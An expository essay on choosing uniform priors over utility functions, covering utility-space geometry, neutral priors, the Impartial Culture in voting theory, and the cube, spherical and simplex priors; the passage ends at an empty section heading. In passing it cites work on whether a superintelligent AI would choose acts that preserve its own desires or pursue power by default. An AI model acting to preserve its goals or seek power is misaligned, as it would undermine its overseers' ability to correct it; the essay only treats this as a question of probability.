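# Choosing a uniform prior over utility functions

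## What is a prior over utility functions a prior over?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers whichever option gives it the highest number on average. A prior over utility functions is a probability distribution over what the agent might want, fixed before anyone has watched it choose. Voting theorists use these priors to simulate electorates, and philosophers use them to reason about agents whose aims they do not know. Someone who knows nothing about the agent will naturally want a uniform prior, which spreads the probability evenly over all the possibilities, but it is much less clear what "evenly" means here or whether only one distribution fits that description.

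Suppose an agent is about to get a holiday in Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff (the destinations come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015)), and an observer has no idea which of them it would like. The observer can't say for certain whether the agent would choose a sure trip to Bangkok over a coin flip between the other two, but could give odds. Odds require probabilities over the agent's possible preferences, so the observer first has to list those preferences. The list needs some care because the obvious one counts the same preference many times.

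### From preferences to numbers

The three holidays are the *options*. In general there are m options, and they are mutually exclusive. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over the options, such as the coin flip above. A sure trip to Bangkok is also a lottery, one that gives Bangkok probability 1. A *utility vector* lists one number for each option, and the *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the options' probabilities. With utilities (0, 1, 3) for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, the coin flip has expected utility ½·0 + ½·3 = 1.5. The sure trip to Bangkok has expected utility 1, so the agent chooses the coin flip.

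John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility vector if and only if its preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. Transitivity requires that if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that if B falls between A and C in its preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. Independence requires that if it likes B at least as much as A, it still does when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

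People break the independence condition quite reliably. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, recount an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 82% of respondents preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, while 83% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair of gambles is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so no utility vector fits both majority choices, and a prior over utility functions leaves out anyone who makes both. Such a prior represents ignorance about what an agent wants but assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

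Utilities contain more information than a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but encumbered 5, and staying dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking of the three outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The middle outcome is halfway up from worst to best in the first case and a third of the way up in the second. Leaving the umbrella gives a 40% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, so it is worse than the middle outcome in the first case and better in the second.

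But the numbers also carry less information than they appear to, because different vectors can represent the same preferences. Under (5, 7, 11), Bangkok has utility 7 and the coin flip has 8, so the agent takes the coin flip, just as it does under (0, 1, 3). Now suppose a gamble gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. The agent is indifferent between this gamble and Bangkok when 3p = 1 under the first vector, (0, 1, 3), and when 5 + 6p = 7 under the second, and both equations give p = 1/3. The answers match because doubling every entry of (0, 1, 3) and adding 5 produces (5, 7, 11), and the same operation turns every lottery's expected utility under the first vector into its expected utility under the second. Doubling and adding 5 never changes which of two numbers is larger, so the two vectors rank every pair of lotteries the same way.

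Two vectors u and v represent the same preference exactly when v = a·u + b for some positive number a and some number b, with b added to every entry. So if an observer assigns 20% probability to (0, 1, 3) and 10% to (5, 7, 11), only the sum matters, because the agent would make the same choices under either vector. A prior over utility functions is therefore a prior over classes of vectors, with one class for each preference.

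### The shape of the space

Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) call the set of these classes the *utility space*. Their paper, *Geometry on the Utility Space*, contains the main result on this subject, a theorem about uniform priors. One can build the utility space in two steps.

The first step is to remove the added constant by subtracting each vector's average from its entries, so that they sum to 0. The vector (0, 1, 3) becomes (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3), and (5, 7, 11) becomes exactly twice that, so the two now point in the same direction. This step removes one dimension, so with three options it reduces three-dimensional space to a plane.

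The next step is to remove the scale. In that plane, all the vectors that represent one preference lie on a single ray from the origin, and their distance from the origin has no meaning, so we keep only their direction. With two options, the vectors lie on a line, which has two directions, so the utility space consists of two points, one for each option the agent could prefer. With three options, the directions in the plane form a circle. With four, they form the surface of an ordinary ball, and with m options, a sphere of dimension m − 2.

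The circle for three options has six arcs of 60 degrees, one for each strict ranking of the holidays. Where two arcs meet, the agent is indifferent between two of the holidays. From one end of an arc to the other, the ranking stays the same while the middle holiday goes from being as bad as the worst to being as good as the best. The exact opposite of any preference is directly across the circle from it. For four options, the 24 strict rankings divide the sphere into 24 triangles of equal size, and the preferences with ties make up the edges and corners.

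Durand and colleagues also describe the circle in terms of lotteries. All lotteries over three holidays form a triangle, with each corner representing a certain holiday. An expected-utility maximiser's lines of indifference across this triangle are straight and parallel, and its utility vector is an arrow at right angles to them, pointing towards lotteries it prefers. The arrow's direction determines the agent's preferences.

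Total indifference does not fit on the circle. An agent that is indifferent between all three holidays has a vector like (4, 4, 4), which becomes (0, 0, 0) once the average is subtracted, and the origin has no direction. Adding total indifference as an extra point would put it right next to every other preference. For example, (0, 1, 3), (0, 0.1, 0.3) and (0, 0.01, 0.03) all represent one preference, yet the sequence converges to total indifference. The distance between the two would have to be zero even though they are different preferences, which no notion of distance allows. Durand and colleagues therefore leave total indifference out. They point out that every other kind of tie already has probability zero under a uniform measure on the sphere, so zero is a natural choice here as well, though a modeller could instead give total indifference some positive probability.

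### Two pictures of the same circle

Calculations are easier with one vector representing each class. One common method of choosing it sets the lowest utility to 0 and the highest to 1, which turns (0, 1, 3) into (0, 1/3, 1). Another common method sets the sum of the utilities to 0 and the sum of their squares to 1, which turns the same vector into roughly (−0.62, −0.15, 0.77).

For three options, the 0-to-1 vectors form a closed loop along six edges of a cube, and the vectors with sum 0 and sum of squares 1 form a circle. Each point on one loop represents the same preferences as exactly one point on the other, so the two loops represent the possible preferences equally well. Neither can be used to compare how strongly two agents want something. Durand and colleagues give the example of one agent at (0.00, 0.71, −0.71) and another at (0.57, 0.22, −0.79), and stress that the second agent need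 not dislike the third option any more than the first does. The rule for choosing a representative is only a convention, and it doesn't put the two agents' utilities in a common unit.

Spreading probability evenly along the loop of cube edges gives a different prior from spreading it evenly along the circle. Let t be the position of the middle holiday on the 0-to-1 scale. Equal steps in t cover equal lengths along an edge of the cube, but not along the matching arc of the circle. The angle of a preference, measured from the middle of its arc, has tangent (2t − 1)/√3, so a step in t near ½ covers more of the circle than the same step near 0 or 1.

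The walker takes the umbrella if their utility for the middle outcome is above 0.4. For an observer who knows only how the walker ranks the three outcomes, the probability of this is 60% if equal lengths on the cube's edges are equally likely, and 61% if equal lengths on the circle are equally likely.

The gap of one percentage point is small, but we can't choose between the two loops by requiring that the options be treated alike, since both loops do that, and one could draw many others. Chambers and Echenique face the same difficulty in a different problem, measuring the distance between two utility functions. They observe that transforming the functions could make this distance "as small or as large as one could desire". They normalise the functions to the range from 0 to 1, and say explicitly that their results would be meaningless without some such normalisation.

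### Measure, density, prior

A *probability measure* on the utility space assigns each region a number between 0 and 1. The whole space gets 1, and the numbers for regions that do not overlap add up to the number for the combined region. A single point on the circle usually gets 0, just as a dart has probability zero of landing on any exact point of a board.

Durand and colleagues point out that if every individual preference has probability zero, it is unclear what it means to call one more probable than another. We can compare the probabilities of the regions around them, but only if the regions are the same size, which requires a way of measuring size. The usual remedy is to fix a *reference measure* and describe every other measure by its *density* relative to the reference. The density at a point is the factor by which a measure gives more or less probability than the reference does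 close to that point.

The two loops give a worked example. Take the even spread along the cube edges as the reference. The even spread along the circle then has density

6√3 / (π(3 + (2t − 1)²)),

which is about 1.10 where the middle option lies halfway up and about 0.83 where it is level with the best or the worst. Relative to the cube edges, then, the circle's measure favours agents with a middling second choice. Swap the roles and it is the measure on the edges that looks slanted, towards agents whose second choice is nearly as good as their first or nearly as bad as their last. Each measure is flat by its own standard.

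A *prior* is a probability measure that gives the observer's probabilities before any evidence, which here means the agent's choices. If the agent picks Bangkok over Amsterdam, the observer rules out half of the circle and rescales the probability on the other half to total 1. On either even spread, the probability that the agent also prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because this holds in two of the three remaining rankings.

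Working with classes of vectors also makes a uniform prior possible. There is no uniform probability distribution over all triples of numbers, because any positive constant density over an infinite volume adds up to infinity. The circle and its higher-dimensional analogues have finite size, so a uniform distribution over them exists once we define "uniform".

Economists already use probability measures over utility functions. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, call such a measure a random utility function and work out which patterns of random choice it can produce. One of their conditions is that adding lotteries to a menu never makes the agent more likely to pick a lottery already on it. Their measure describes how choices vary, so behaviour is evidence about it, whereas an observer adopts a uniform prior before seeing any behaviour.

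### Ignorance or yardstick

One might want two quite different things from a uniform measure on the utility space, and they are easy to confuse.

A prior over utility functions might be meant to express ignorance about a single agent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers a superintelligent AI, Sia, about whose desires "we know nothing at all". Gallow spreads probability over all the desires Sia could have and asks whether she is more likely than chance to choose certain acts, such as those that preserve her desires. The resulting probabilities are forecasts of Sia's choices, and they can only be as good as the initial distribution over her desires.

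A prior over utility functions can also serve as a baseline for describing the preferences people actually have. Durand and colleagues claim only this for their measure. They started from the Impartial Culture, a standard model in voting theory in which each voter independently draws a strict ranking of the candidates, with all rankings equally probable. They wanted a counterpart for voters with utilities and found infinitely many, so they added a condition that singled out the uniform measure on the round sphere. They write that they are not trying to represent real preferences, which would require observation. Instead, a researcher with data on an electorate can plot its density relative to the uniform measure, and a region of high density indicates a trend in that population. They say that anyone with further information, for example about where the candidates stand on a political spectrum,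 should put it into the model, though they also speak of adding as little information as possible, which sounds like a claim about ignorance.

Statisticians have had a similar argument about priors in general. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, distinguish two interpretations of a default prior: it formally represents ignorance, or people choose it by public agreement, like units of length and weight. They say the field had largely moved to the second, and trace the shift to Harold Jeffreys. In 1931 Jeffreys held that a proposition has exactly one probability given a set of data, but by 1955 he was suggesting that an international agreement could settle the choice among equally good methods. He replied "but who needs a definition?" when Leonard Savage objected that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely.

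The parallel is imperfect, because a statistician's conventional prior still goes into an inference, whereas the yardstick of Durand and colleagues need not. But it does show that a yardstick has to meet a much lower standard than a prior meant to represent ignorance. If two researchers describe the same electorate, one against the circle and the other against the cube edges, a cluster of voters may look somewhat denser to one than to the other, but the formula above converts each description into the other without losing any information about the electorate. A conversion formula doesn't help an observer who has to bet on one unknown walker, because the observer needs a single probability, and ignorance can't justify both 60% and 61%.

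## How much does treating the options alike settle?

The even spreads along the cube edges and along the circle both treat the three holidays alike. That seems the right place to start for an observer who knows nothing about the agent's tastes. Treating the holidays alike fixes the probability of every ranking, but it leaves open nearly everything about how strong the agent's preferences are.

### Neutral priors

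There are m! ways to relabel m options, where m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m. Three options have six relabellings, and four have 24. A relabelling rearranges the entries of every utility vector in the same way. For example, if Amsterdam and Cardiff swap names, (0, 1, 3) becomes (3, 1, 0). A prior is *neutral* if no relabelling changes the probability of any region of the utility space. Under a neutral prior, the agent is as likely to prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok as to prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, because the swap turns the region where the first preference holds into the region where the second does.

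In voting theory, neutrality usually means that if every voter swaps two candidates on the ballot, the voting rule should swap them in the result. This doesn't by itself justify a neutral prior, since a fair rule can operate in an electorate where one candidate is far more popular than the rest. The argument for a neutral prior in voting research is generality. Durand and colleagues recommend a model that is as neutral as possible for studying a voting system without a particular application in mind. If the model favoured one candidate, its results would partly reflect that candidate's popularity.

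Suppose an observer faces a single unknown agent, and everything the observer knows stays true when Bangkok and Cardiff swap names. Then any evidence that the agent likes Bangkok best is equally evidence that it likes Cardiff best, so the observer has no reason to consider one more likely than the other.

If a neutral prior gives ties probability zero, all strict rankings are equally likely, because relabelling the options can turn any strict ranking into any other. There are m! strict rankings, so each has probability 1/m!. A given option comes first in (m − 1)! of them, so it is the best with probability (m − 1)!/m! = 1/m. By the same reasoning, it is the worst with probability 1/m, and it beats any other given option with probability 1/2.

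The condition about ties matters. Suppose an observer is certain that the agent dislikes exactly one of the three holidays and is indifferent between the other two, with each holiday equally likely to be the disliked one. This prior is neutral, but no holiday is ever the single best.

### The Impartial Culture

Voting theorists used this distribution over rankings long before anyone looked for a version with utilities. In *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud (1952) asked how often majority voting produces a cycle, in which most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Historical records could supply only isolated examples, so he counted the possible cases. Three voters can each hold any of six rankings, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Twelve of them, or 5.6%, produce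 a cycle. In six of the twelve, the voters hold A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B in some order, and in the other six they hold the reverse of those rankings.

The share rises with the number of voters, towards a limit of

1 − (3/π)·arccos(1/√3) ≈ 8.8%.

Monjardet reports in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper* that English-speaking researchers cited the paper mainly for this formula, which Guilbaud had barely explained. Guilbaud used the figure as a baseline, writing that if cycles occurred much more often than one time in ten over a long run of observations, it would be reasonable to look for a specific cause.

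The term "culture" came later, and Gillett (1978), in *Collective Choice*, credits it to a 1968 paper by Mark Garman and Morton Kamien. It means a probability distribution over rankings that is the same for every member of a group. Gehrlein (1983), in *Condorcet's Paradox*, defines the Impartial Culture by giving each ranking probability 1/m!, the same value that follows from neutrality. This definition also agrees with Guilbaud's method of counting. Fishburn, Gehrlein and Maskin count the combinations of rankings with a given property and divide by (m!)ⁿ, the total number for n voters. Under the Impartial Culture all (m!)ⁿ combinations are equally probable, so this proportion is the probability of the property.

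Gillett lists many assumptions the model makes about voters, including that they are never indifferent between options, that they form their rankings independently, and that all rankings come from the same distribution. Voters who conform to their neighbours or vote strategically do not fit the model. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) say in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* that researchers widely acknowledge the model is unrealistic, but that textbooks still repeat conclusions drawn from it.

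Any neutral prior without ties extends the Impartial Culture to utilities if each voter draws from it independently. All such extensions give the same probabilities for rankings, but they can lead to different choices when the choice depends on how far apart the options are in utility.

### A sure thing against a coin flip

Would the agent take Amsterdam for certain over a coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff? If Amsterdam is its favourite, which has probability 1/3, it takes Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is its least favourite, which also has probability 1/3, it takes the coin flip. In the remaining third of cases Amsterdam is in the middle, and the agent takes it if it lies more than halfway up from the worst holiday to the best. Let q be the probability that the middle holiday lies more than halfway up. Under a neutral prior, q is the same whichever holiday is in the middle, so the agent chooses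 Amsterdam with probability

1/3 + q/3.

Neutrality puts no limit on q. An observer might be certain that the agent's utilities are 0, 0.1 and 1 in some order, with all six orders equally probable. This prior is neutral, q is 0, and the agent chooses Amsterdam with probability 1/3. If the utilities are instead 0, 0.9 and 1, q is 1 and the probability of choosing Amsterdam is 2/3. Adding options does not narrow this range. If the utilities are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on in random order, the middle utility of any three options is always far below halfway between the other two, so the probability is again 1/3.

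*Reversal symmetry* removes this freedom. It requires any region of preferences to be as probable as the region of their exact opposites. Reversing preferences turns every agent that would take Amsterdam into one that would take the coin flip, and vice versa, so the two choices must be equally probable. Each has probability 1/2 if indifference has probability zero.

For rankings alone, reversal symmetry adds nothing to neutrality, because relabelling the options can reverse any ranking. For example, swapping A and C reverses A > B > C. The Impartial Culture therefore automatically meets Gehrlein's definition of a *dual culture*, in which each ranking is as probable as its reverse. For utilities, reversal symmetry is an extra condition. The opposite of an agent with utilities 0, 0.1 and 1 has utilities 1, 0.9 and 0, and relabelling the options cannot change the middle utility from 0.1 to 0.9.

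Whether an observer should accept reversal symmetry depends on what they believe about people's preferences. An observer may know nothing about the three holidays and still believe that people more often have one strong favourite than one strong aversion. That observer should keep neutrality and reject reversal symmetry. Someone with no view on which is more common has the same reason to accept reversal symmetry as to accept neutrality, since nothing they know distinguishes the two cases. Expected utility theory treats better and worse as mirror images, and *Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) defends a general principle of this kind: if we reverse the values of all outcomes and keep the ratios of the differences between them, the comparison of any two gambles should flip. This principle is about how to rank gambles given the values of their outcomes, so we can use it to work out what an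 agent's opposite would choose, but not how probable that opposite is.

Even together, the two conditions allow a wide range of predictions. The walker from the previous section takes the umbrella if the middle outcome lies more than 0.4 of the way from the worst outcome to the best. For an observer who knows only the walker's ranking, neutral priors allow any probability from 0 to 1 that the walker takes it. Adding reversal symmetry raises the minimum to 1/2, since at least half the probability must then lie at or above the halfway point, but the maximum is still 1.

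### Independent agents and independent utilities

Models of preferences often combine neutrality with one of two independence assumptions, and it is easy to mistake either assumption for neutrality itself.

*Independence between agents* means that one agent's preferences carry no information about another's. It is irrelevant to a prior over a single agent, and neutrality doesn't imply it. *Map of Elections* (Szufa, 2024) describes "identity" elections, in which the modeller draws one ranking at random and gives it to every voter. Each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, as in the Impartial Culture, but the voters always agree, so a majority cycle is impossible. Guilbaud's 5.6% therefore depends on the voters being independent as well as on the candidates being treated equally. Independence doesn't imply neutrality either, because voters can draw their rankings independently from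 a culture that strongly favours one candidate.

Szufa also describes an urn model that lies between the two extremes. The urn starts with one copy of each ranking, and after each draw the modeller puts the ranking back along with some extra copies of it. Suppose there are three candidates and one extra copy each time. If the first ten voters all draw A > B > C, the urn then holds 16 rankings, 11 of them A > B > C, so the eleventh voter agrees with probability 11/16. Under the Impartial Culture the probability is still 1/6. Someone who knew nothing about an electorate would surely learn something from ten identical votes. The Impartial Culture draws votes independently from a known distribution, which describes an observer who is already certain of that distribution. It is therefore easier to defend as a yardstick than as a model of ignorance about an electorate.

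*Independence between utilities* concerns the options, even when there is only one agent. It means that the modeller draws each option's utility separately from one common distribution. This always gives a neutral prior, but it is not the only way to get one. Suppose the utilities are 0, 0.1 and 1, assigned to the options in random order. This prior treats the options alike, but the utilities are not independent, because if Amsterdam has utility 1, Bangkok cannot. Treating the options alike is a weaker property than independence. Probability theorists call it *exchangeability*, which means that rearranging the utilities leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

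Independence is also a property of how the utility vectors are drawn, more than of the preferences they represent. Suppose a modeller draws three utilities independently and then multiplies all three by the same random positive number. The utilities are generally no longer independent, because if one is very large, it is more likely that the multiplier was large and that the others are large too. But each vector still represents the same preference as before, so the prior over preferences has not changed.

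Making the utilities independent does not settle the coin flip either. If the utilities are the squares of three numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the middle option tends to be closer to the worst than to the best, and the agent takes Amsterdam over the coin flip with probability about 0.46. If each utility is instead 10 to the power of a number drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1,000, the highest utility is nearly always far larger than the other two, and the probability is very close to 1/3. Getting 1/2 requires a further assumption, for example that the common distribution is symmetric about its centre, which makes the prior reversal-symmetric.

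### When the options are not alike

The main objection to neutrality is that options are usually related to one another, and relabelling ignores those relations. If the options are £10, £20 and £30, a neutral prior without ties gives probability 1/3 to the agent liking £10 best, though few observers would bet at those odds. Durand and colleagues say their framework does not cover money, because sums of money have a natural order independent of anyone's preferences.

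Political candidates often have an order too, such as a left–right spectrum. A voter who ranks candidates by their distance from the voter's own position on the spectrum never puts the middle one of three candidates last. Theorists call these preferences *single-peaked* because support rises up to some point on the spectrum and falls after it. With ten candidates in a known order, only 512 of the 3,628,800 strict rankings are single-peaked, but a neutral prior spreads its probability over all 3,628,800. This affects election results as well as individual rankings because, as Gillett notes, majority cycles cannot occur if all voters have single-peaked preferences on the same spectrum.

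Plans are a less obvious example. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility and cares only about which activity it ends up doing. It will visit a museum or a cinema if it rains, and a beach or a zoo if it stays dry, and the options are the four possible plans. A plan's expected utility is the sum of one term for rain and one for dry weather. So if museum-and-beach is the best plan, cinema-and-zoo must be the worst. The same reasoning applies whichever plan is best, so only 8 of the 24 strict rankings are possible. A neutral prior over the plans would give probability 2/3 to the impossible rankings. Here the observer can see that the prior is wrong without knowing the agent's tastes.

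Durand and colleagues can accept all of these examples, since they claim neutrality only for options with no prior structure. A modeller who knows of some structure can keep only the relabellings that preserve it. If the modeller knows the order of three candidates on a spectrum but has no idea which way the voter leans, the only relabelling left is the one that swaps left and right. The left and right candidates are then equally likely to be the voter's favourite, but the centre candidate's chance can be anything from 0 to 1. For sums of money no relabelling is left, so symmetry does not constrain the prior at all.

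This reply protects the theorem but narrows its use. The narrowing matters little if the prior serves only as a yardstick, because a left–right spectrum in a real electorate then shows up as high density on the single-peaked rankings. It matters more to an observer who wants a prior for betting on an unknown agent, because real options nearly always have some structure that the observer knows about.

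Structure causes fewer problems when the observer doesn't know where each candidate fits into it. Szufa describes two standard ways of generating single-peaked elections, and both begin by putting the candidates in a random order along the spectrum. This matches the uncertainty of someone who knows that a spectrum exists but not where any candidate stands on it. For that observer, every ranking by a single voter still has probability 1/m!, so neutrality still holds. The voters' rankings are no longer independent, however, because all the voters share the same unknown spectrum and each ballot gives some information about it.

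## Why do many different priors meet the same conditions?

Even when the observer knows of no structure among the options, so that a neutral prior is clearly appropriate, there are many neutral priors to choose from. Any prior that draws voters independently and treats candidates symmetrically reproduces the rankings of the Impartial Culture, and Durand and colleagues write that "an infinity of distributions meet these conditions".

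Independence between voters doesn't narrow the choice of prior, because it leaves open which prior each voter's preferences are drawn from. Neutrality narrows it only a little, because relabelling the options can turn a given preference into only a few others.

### Few relabellings, many preferences

An agent might assign utilities 0, 0.1 and 1 to holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Reassigning these three utilities among the holidays can produce six preferences, counting the original. Mathematicians call this set an *orbit*. With m options, an orbit has at most m! members, and it has fewer if some utilities are equal. For example, the orbit of (0, 0, 1) has three.

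Relabelling can turn any member of an orbit into any other, so a neutral prior must give all members of an orbit the same probability. The observer can still divide the probability between orbits in any way, because no relabelling turns a member of one orbit into a member of another. The previous section's two examples, with utilities of 0, 0.1 and 1 or of 0, 0.9 and 1 in random order, each put all the probability on one orbit. Another neutral prior gives each of those two orbits a probability of 1/2, split equally among its six members.

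Koning (2023) gives the general rule in *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values*. On each orbit, only the uniform distribution is unchanged by relabelling. The neutral priors are exactly the mixtures of these uniform distributions. So one can draw from a neutral prior by first choosing an orbit by any method and then choosing uniformly among its members.

*Global optimality under amenable symmetry constraints* (2024) gives a small example with two options, each with utility 0 or 1. There are four utility vectors, and the probability distributions over them form a tetrahedron, with certainty of one vector at each corner. Swapping the options exchanges (0, 1) and (1, 0) and leaves (0, 0) and (1, 1) unchanged, so there are three orbits. The neutral distributions form a triangle inside the tetrahedron. Its corners are the uniform distributions on the three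 orbits, and its other points are mixtures of these.

This also explains why the Impartial Culture is unique. The strict rankings form a single orbit, and there is only one way to spread probability evenly over it. The same is true of utilities over two options if the agent is not indifferent, since the utility space then has only two points. With three options, each orbit contains at most six points of the circle, so there are infinitely many orbits.

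For three options, the number t identifies the orbit, where t is the position of the middle option between the worst (0) and the best (1). Relabelling the options does not change t. A neutral prior without ties therefore consists of equal probabilities for the six rankings and any distribution for t between 0 and 1. With m options there are m − 2 such positions, which can have any joint distribution.

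Averaging even a heavily biased prior over all the relabellings produces a neutral one, as Koning also describes. An observer who was certain that the utilities were (0, 1, 3) would end up with those three numbers in random order, and so would be certain that t is 1/3. The averaging removes the bias towards particular holidays but keeps all the observer's assumptions about how far apart the utilities are.

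Koning mainly studies how to test whether data come from a process that ignores labels. The result of such a test depends only on which member of an orbit turned up, not on which orbit it came from. Suppose every voter in a large electorate rates their second choice of three candidates exactly a tenth of the way up from worst to best. This pattern would be striking, but it would not be evidence against neutrality if all six rankings were equally common.

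Reversal symmetry doesn't single out one prior either. It adds one more transformation, which at most doubles the size of an orbit. With three options, it requires the distribution of t to be symmetric about 1/2, and infinitely many distributions meet that condition.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a different set of conditions to define a "randomly generated utility function". All rearrangements of a utility vector must be equally likely, every point in the cube of utilities from 0 to 1 must have non-zero density, and total indifference must have probability zero. The density condition excludes a prior confined to one orbit, but it allows one that comes close. For example, an observer could draw from the whole cube 1% of the time and from tiny regions around the six arrangements of 0, 0.1 and 1 the rest of the time. A theorem that needs only these conditions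 is useful because it holds for every prior that meets them, but an observer who wants the odds of a particular choice still has to pick a prior.

Only the uniform prior stays the same under every rotation of the circle. Rotations can carry any point of the circle to any other, so the whole circle is one orbit. But most rotations are not relabellings of the holidays. For example, a rotation of 10 degrees can turn an agent whose middle holiday is halfway between its worst and best into one whose middle holiday is 65% of the way up. Treating the holidays alike doesn't commit an observer to treating those two agents alike.

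### Three uniform priors

Three neutral priors each have some claim to be called "uniform", because each spreads probability evenly over a simple set of utility vectors.

The *cube prior* draws each utility uniformly between 0 and 1, so equal volumes of the cube have equal probability. It is a natural choice for a modeller who imagines agents scoring every option on the same fixed scale.

The *simplex prior* draws uniformly among the vectors whose entries are nonnegative and sum to 1, as if the agent had 100 points to divide among the options. These vectors form a triangle for three options and a tetrahedron for four, and *simplex* is the general name for such shapes.

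The *spherical prior* is the uniform distribution over vectors whose entries sum to 0 and whose squared entries sum to 1. For three options, these vectors form a circle.

All three priors can also be built from independently drawn utilities. For the cube prior this is true by definition. For the simplex prior, the modeller draws each utility from an exponential distribution, whose density at x is e⁻ˣ for positive x. The joint density of three such draws is e^−(x + y + z), which depends only on their sum, so all vectors with the same sum are equally likely. Dividing each vector by its sum then gives a uniform draw from the simplex without changing the agent's preferences.

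For the spherical prior, the modeller draws each utility independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The joint density is proportional to e^(−(x² + y² + z²)/2), which depends only on the vector's length, so all directions are equally likely. The modeller then subtracts the average from each entry, which leaves a vector in the plane, where all directions are still equally likely. Dividing this vector by its length gives a uniform draw from the circle. By the Herschel–Maxwell theorem, which Koning cites, normal distributions with mean zero are the only ones that have independent entries and are unchanged by rotation.

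So a modeller who draws the utilities independently must still choose a distribution. Bertrand's paradox is similar, since "a random chord of a circle" has several reasonable readings that give different answers. But only the shape of the distribution matters, because shifting and rescaling utilities leaves preferences unchanged. Uniform draws between 5 and 20 therefore give the same prior over preferences as uniform draws between 0 and 1.

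With three options, subtracting each utility vector's average from its entries puts all three priors in the same plane. The spherical prior is spread evenly around a circle. The cube prior is spread evenly along the sides of a regular hexagon, which is how the six cube edges from the first section look when viewed along (1, 1, 1). The simplex prior is spread evenly over the area of an equilateral triangle. Only the direction from the centre matters, and slices from the centre to equal lengths of side have equal areas, so this is equivalent to spreading it evenly along the triangle's sides.

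The six relabellings are the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle: three reflections, two rotations by a third of a turn, and one that changes nothing. They all leave the triangle, the hexagon and the circle looking the same, as well as a triangle with rounded corners and many other loops around the centre. An even spread around any of these loops is a neutral prior. With four options, the triangle, hexagon and circle become the surfaces of a tetrahedron, a rhombic dodecahedron (a solid with twelve diamond-shaped faces) and a ball.

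### Where the middle option falls

With three options, the cube, simplex and spherical priors can differ only in the distribution of t.

The cube prior is the simplest case. Once the lowest and highest of the three numbers are known, the remaining one is equally likely to be anywhere between them. So t is uniform between 0 and 1, and the probability that it exceeds x is 1 − x.

For the spherical prior, we need the angle that corresponds to each t. Subtracting the average from (0, t, 1) leaves a vector in the plane. Its component towards (−1, 0, 1), the middle of the arc for this ranking, is 1/√2. Its component towards (−1, 2, −1), at right angles to that, is (2t − 1)/√6. The tangent of the angle from the middle of the arc is the ratio of the two,

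(2t − 1)/√3.

The angle runs from −30 to 30 degrees, and under the spherical prior it is uniform over that range. At t = 3/4 it is 16.1 degrees, which leaves 13.9 of the arc's 60 degrees beyond it, or 23.2%. Differentiating the angle with respect to t and dividing by the length of the arc gives the density of t:

(3√3 / 2π) / (1 − t + t²).

This is the formula from the first section in a shorter form.

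For the simplex prior, the three exponential utilities are like the lifetimes of three light bulbs, each of which fails at a constant rate of 1 per year, however long it has already burned. When the first bulb fails, two are still burning, so the wait for the next failure is exponential with rate 2 and averages half a year. This wait is the lower gap, between the worst option and the middle one. One bulb is then left, so the wait for the last failure is exponential with rate 1 and averages a full year. This wait is the upper gap, between the middle option and the best.

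Call the lower gap L and the upper gap U, so that t = L/(L + U). Then t exceeds x when L is greater than rU, where r = x/(1 − x). For a given U this has probability e^(−2rU), because L has rate 2. Averaging over U gives

1/(1 + 2r) = (1 − x)/(1 + x).

The value of t is 1/3 at x = 1/2 and 1/7 at x = 3/4. The density of t is 2/(1 + t)², which falls from 2 at t = 0 to 1/2 at t = 1.

We can check this result on the triangle. On the side where the worst option has utility 0, the middle option's utility b is uniform between 0 and 1/2, and t = b/(1 − b). So t exceeds 1/2 when b exceeds 1/3, which holds for a third of b's range.

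| Prior | Independent utilities that produce it | Density of t | Chance that t exceeds 1/2 | Chance that t exceeds 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | Uniform | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Spherical | Normal | (3√3 / 2π) / (1 − t + t²) | 50% | 23.2% |
| Simplex | Exponential | 2 / (1 + t)² | 33.3% | 14.3% |

The cube and spherical priors are similar, but the simplex prior is very different from both. Under the simplex prior, the walker from the first section takes the umbrella with probability 43%, compared with about 60% under the other two.

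In *An Information Theory For Preferences*, Abbas reaches the cube prior's distribution of t by a separate argument. Abbas considers a decision maker whose ranking of the options is all we know. With the worst option at 0 and the best at 1, the gaps between neighbouring options are nonnegative and sum to 1. Abbas thinks it reasonable to spread probability evenly over all such lists of gaps, which also maximises entropy. For three options, the two gaps are t and 1 − t, so t is uniform. For any number of options, this gives the same distribution as the cube prior does once the ranking is known.

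Abbas's proposal is easy to confuse with the simplex prior because both spread probability evenly over a simplex. Abbas's simplex consists of lists of nonnegative gaps that sum to 1, and spreading probability evenly over it leads to the cube prior. The simplex prior is instead uniform over a simplex of utilities. Both priors are neutral, yet the chance that t exceeds 1/2 is 50% under the cube prior and 33.3% under the simplex prior.

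### Why the simplex prior is lopsided

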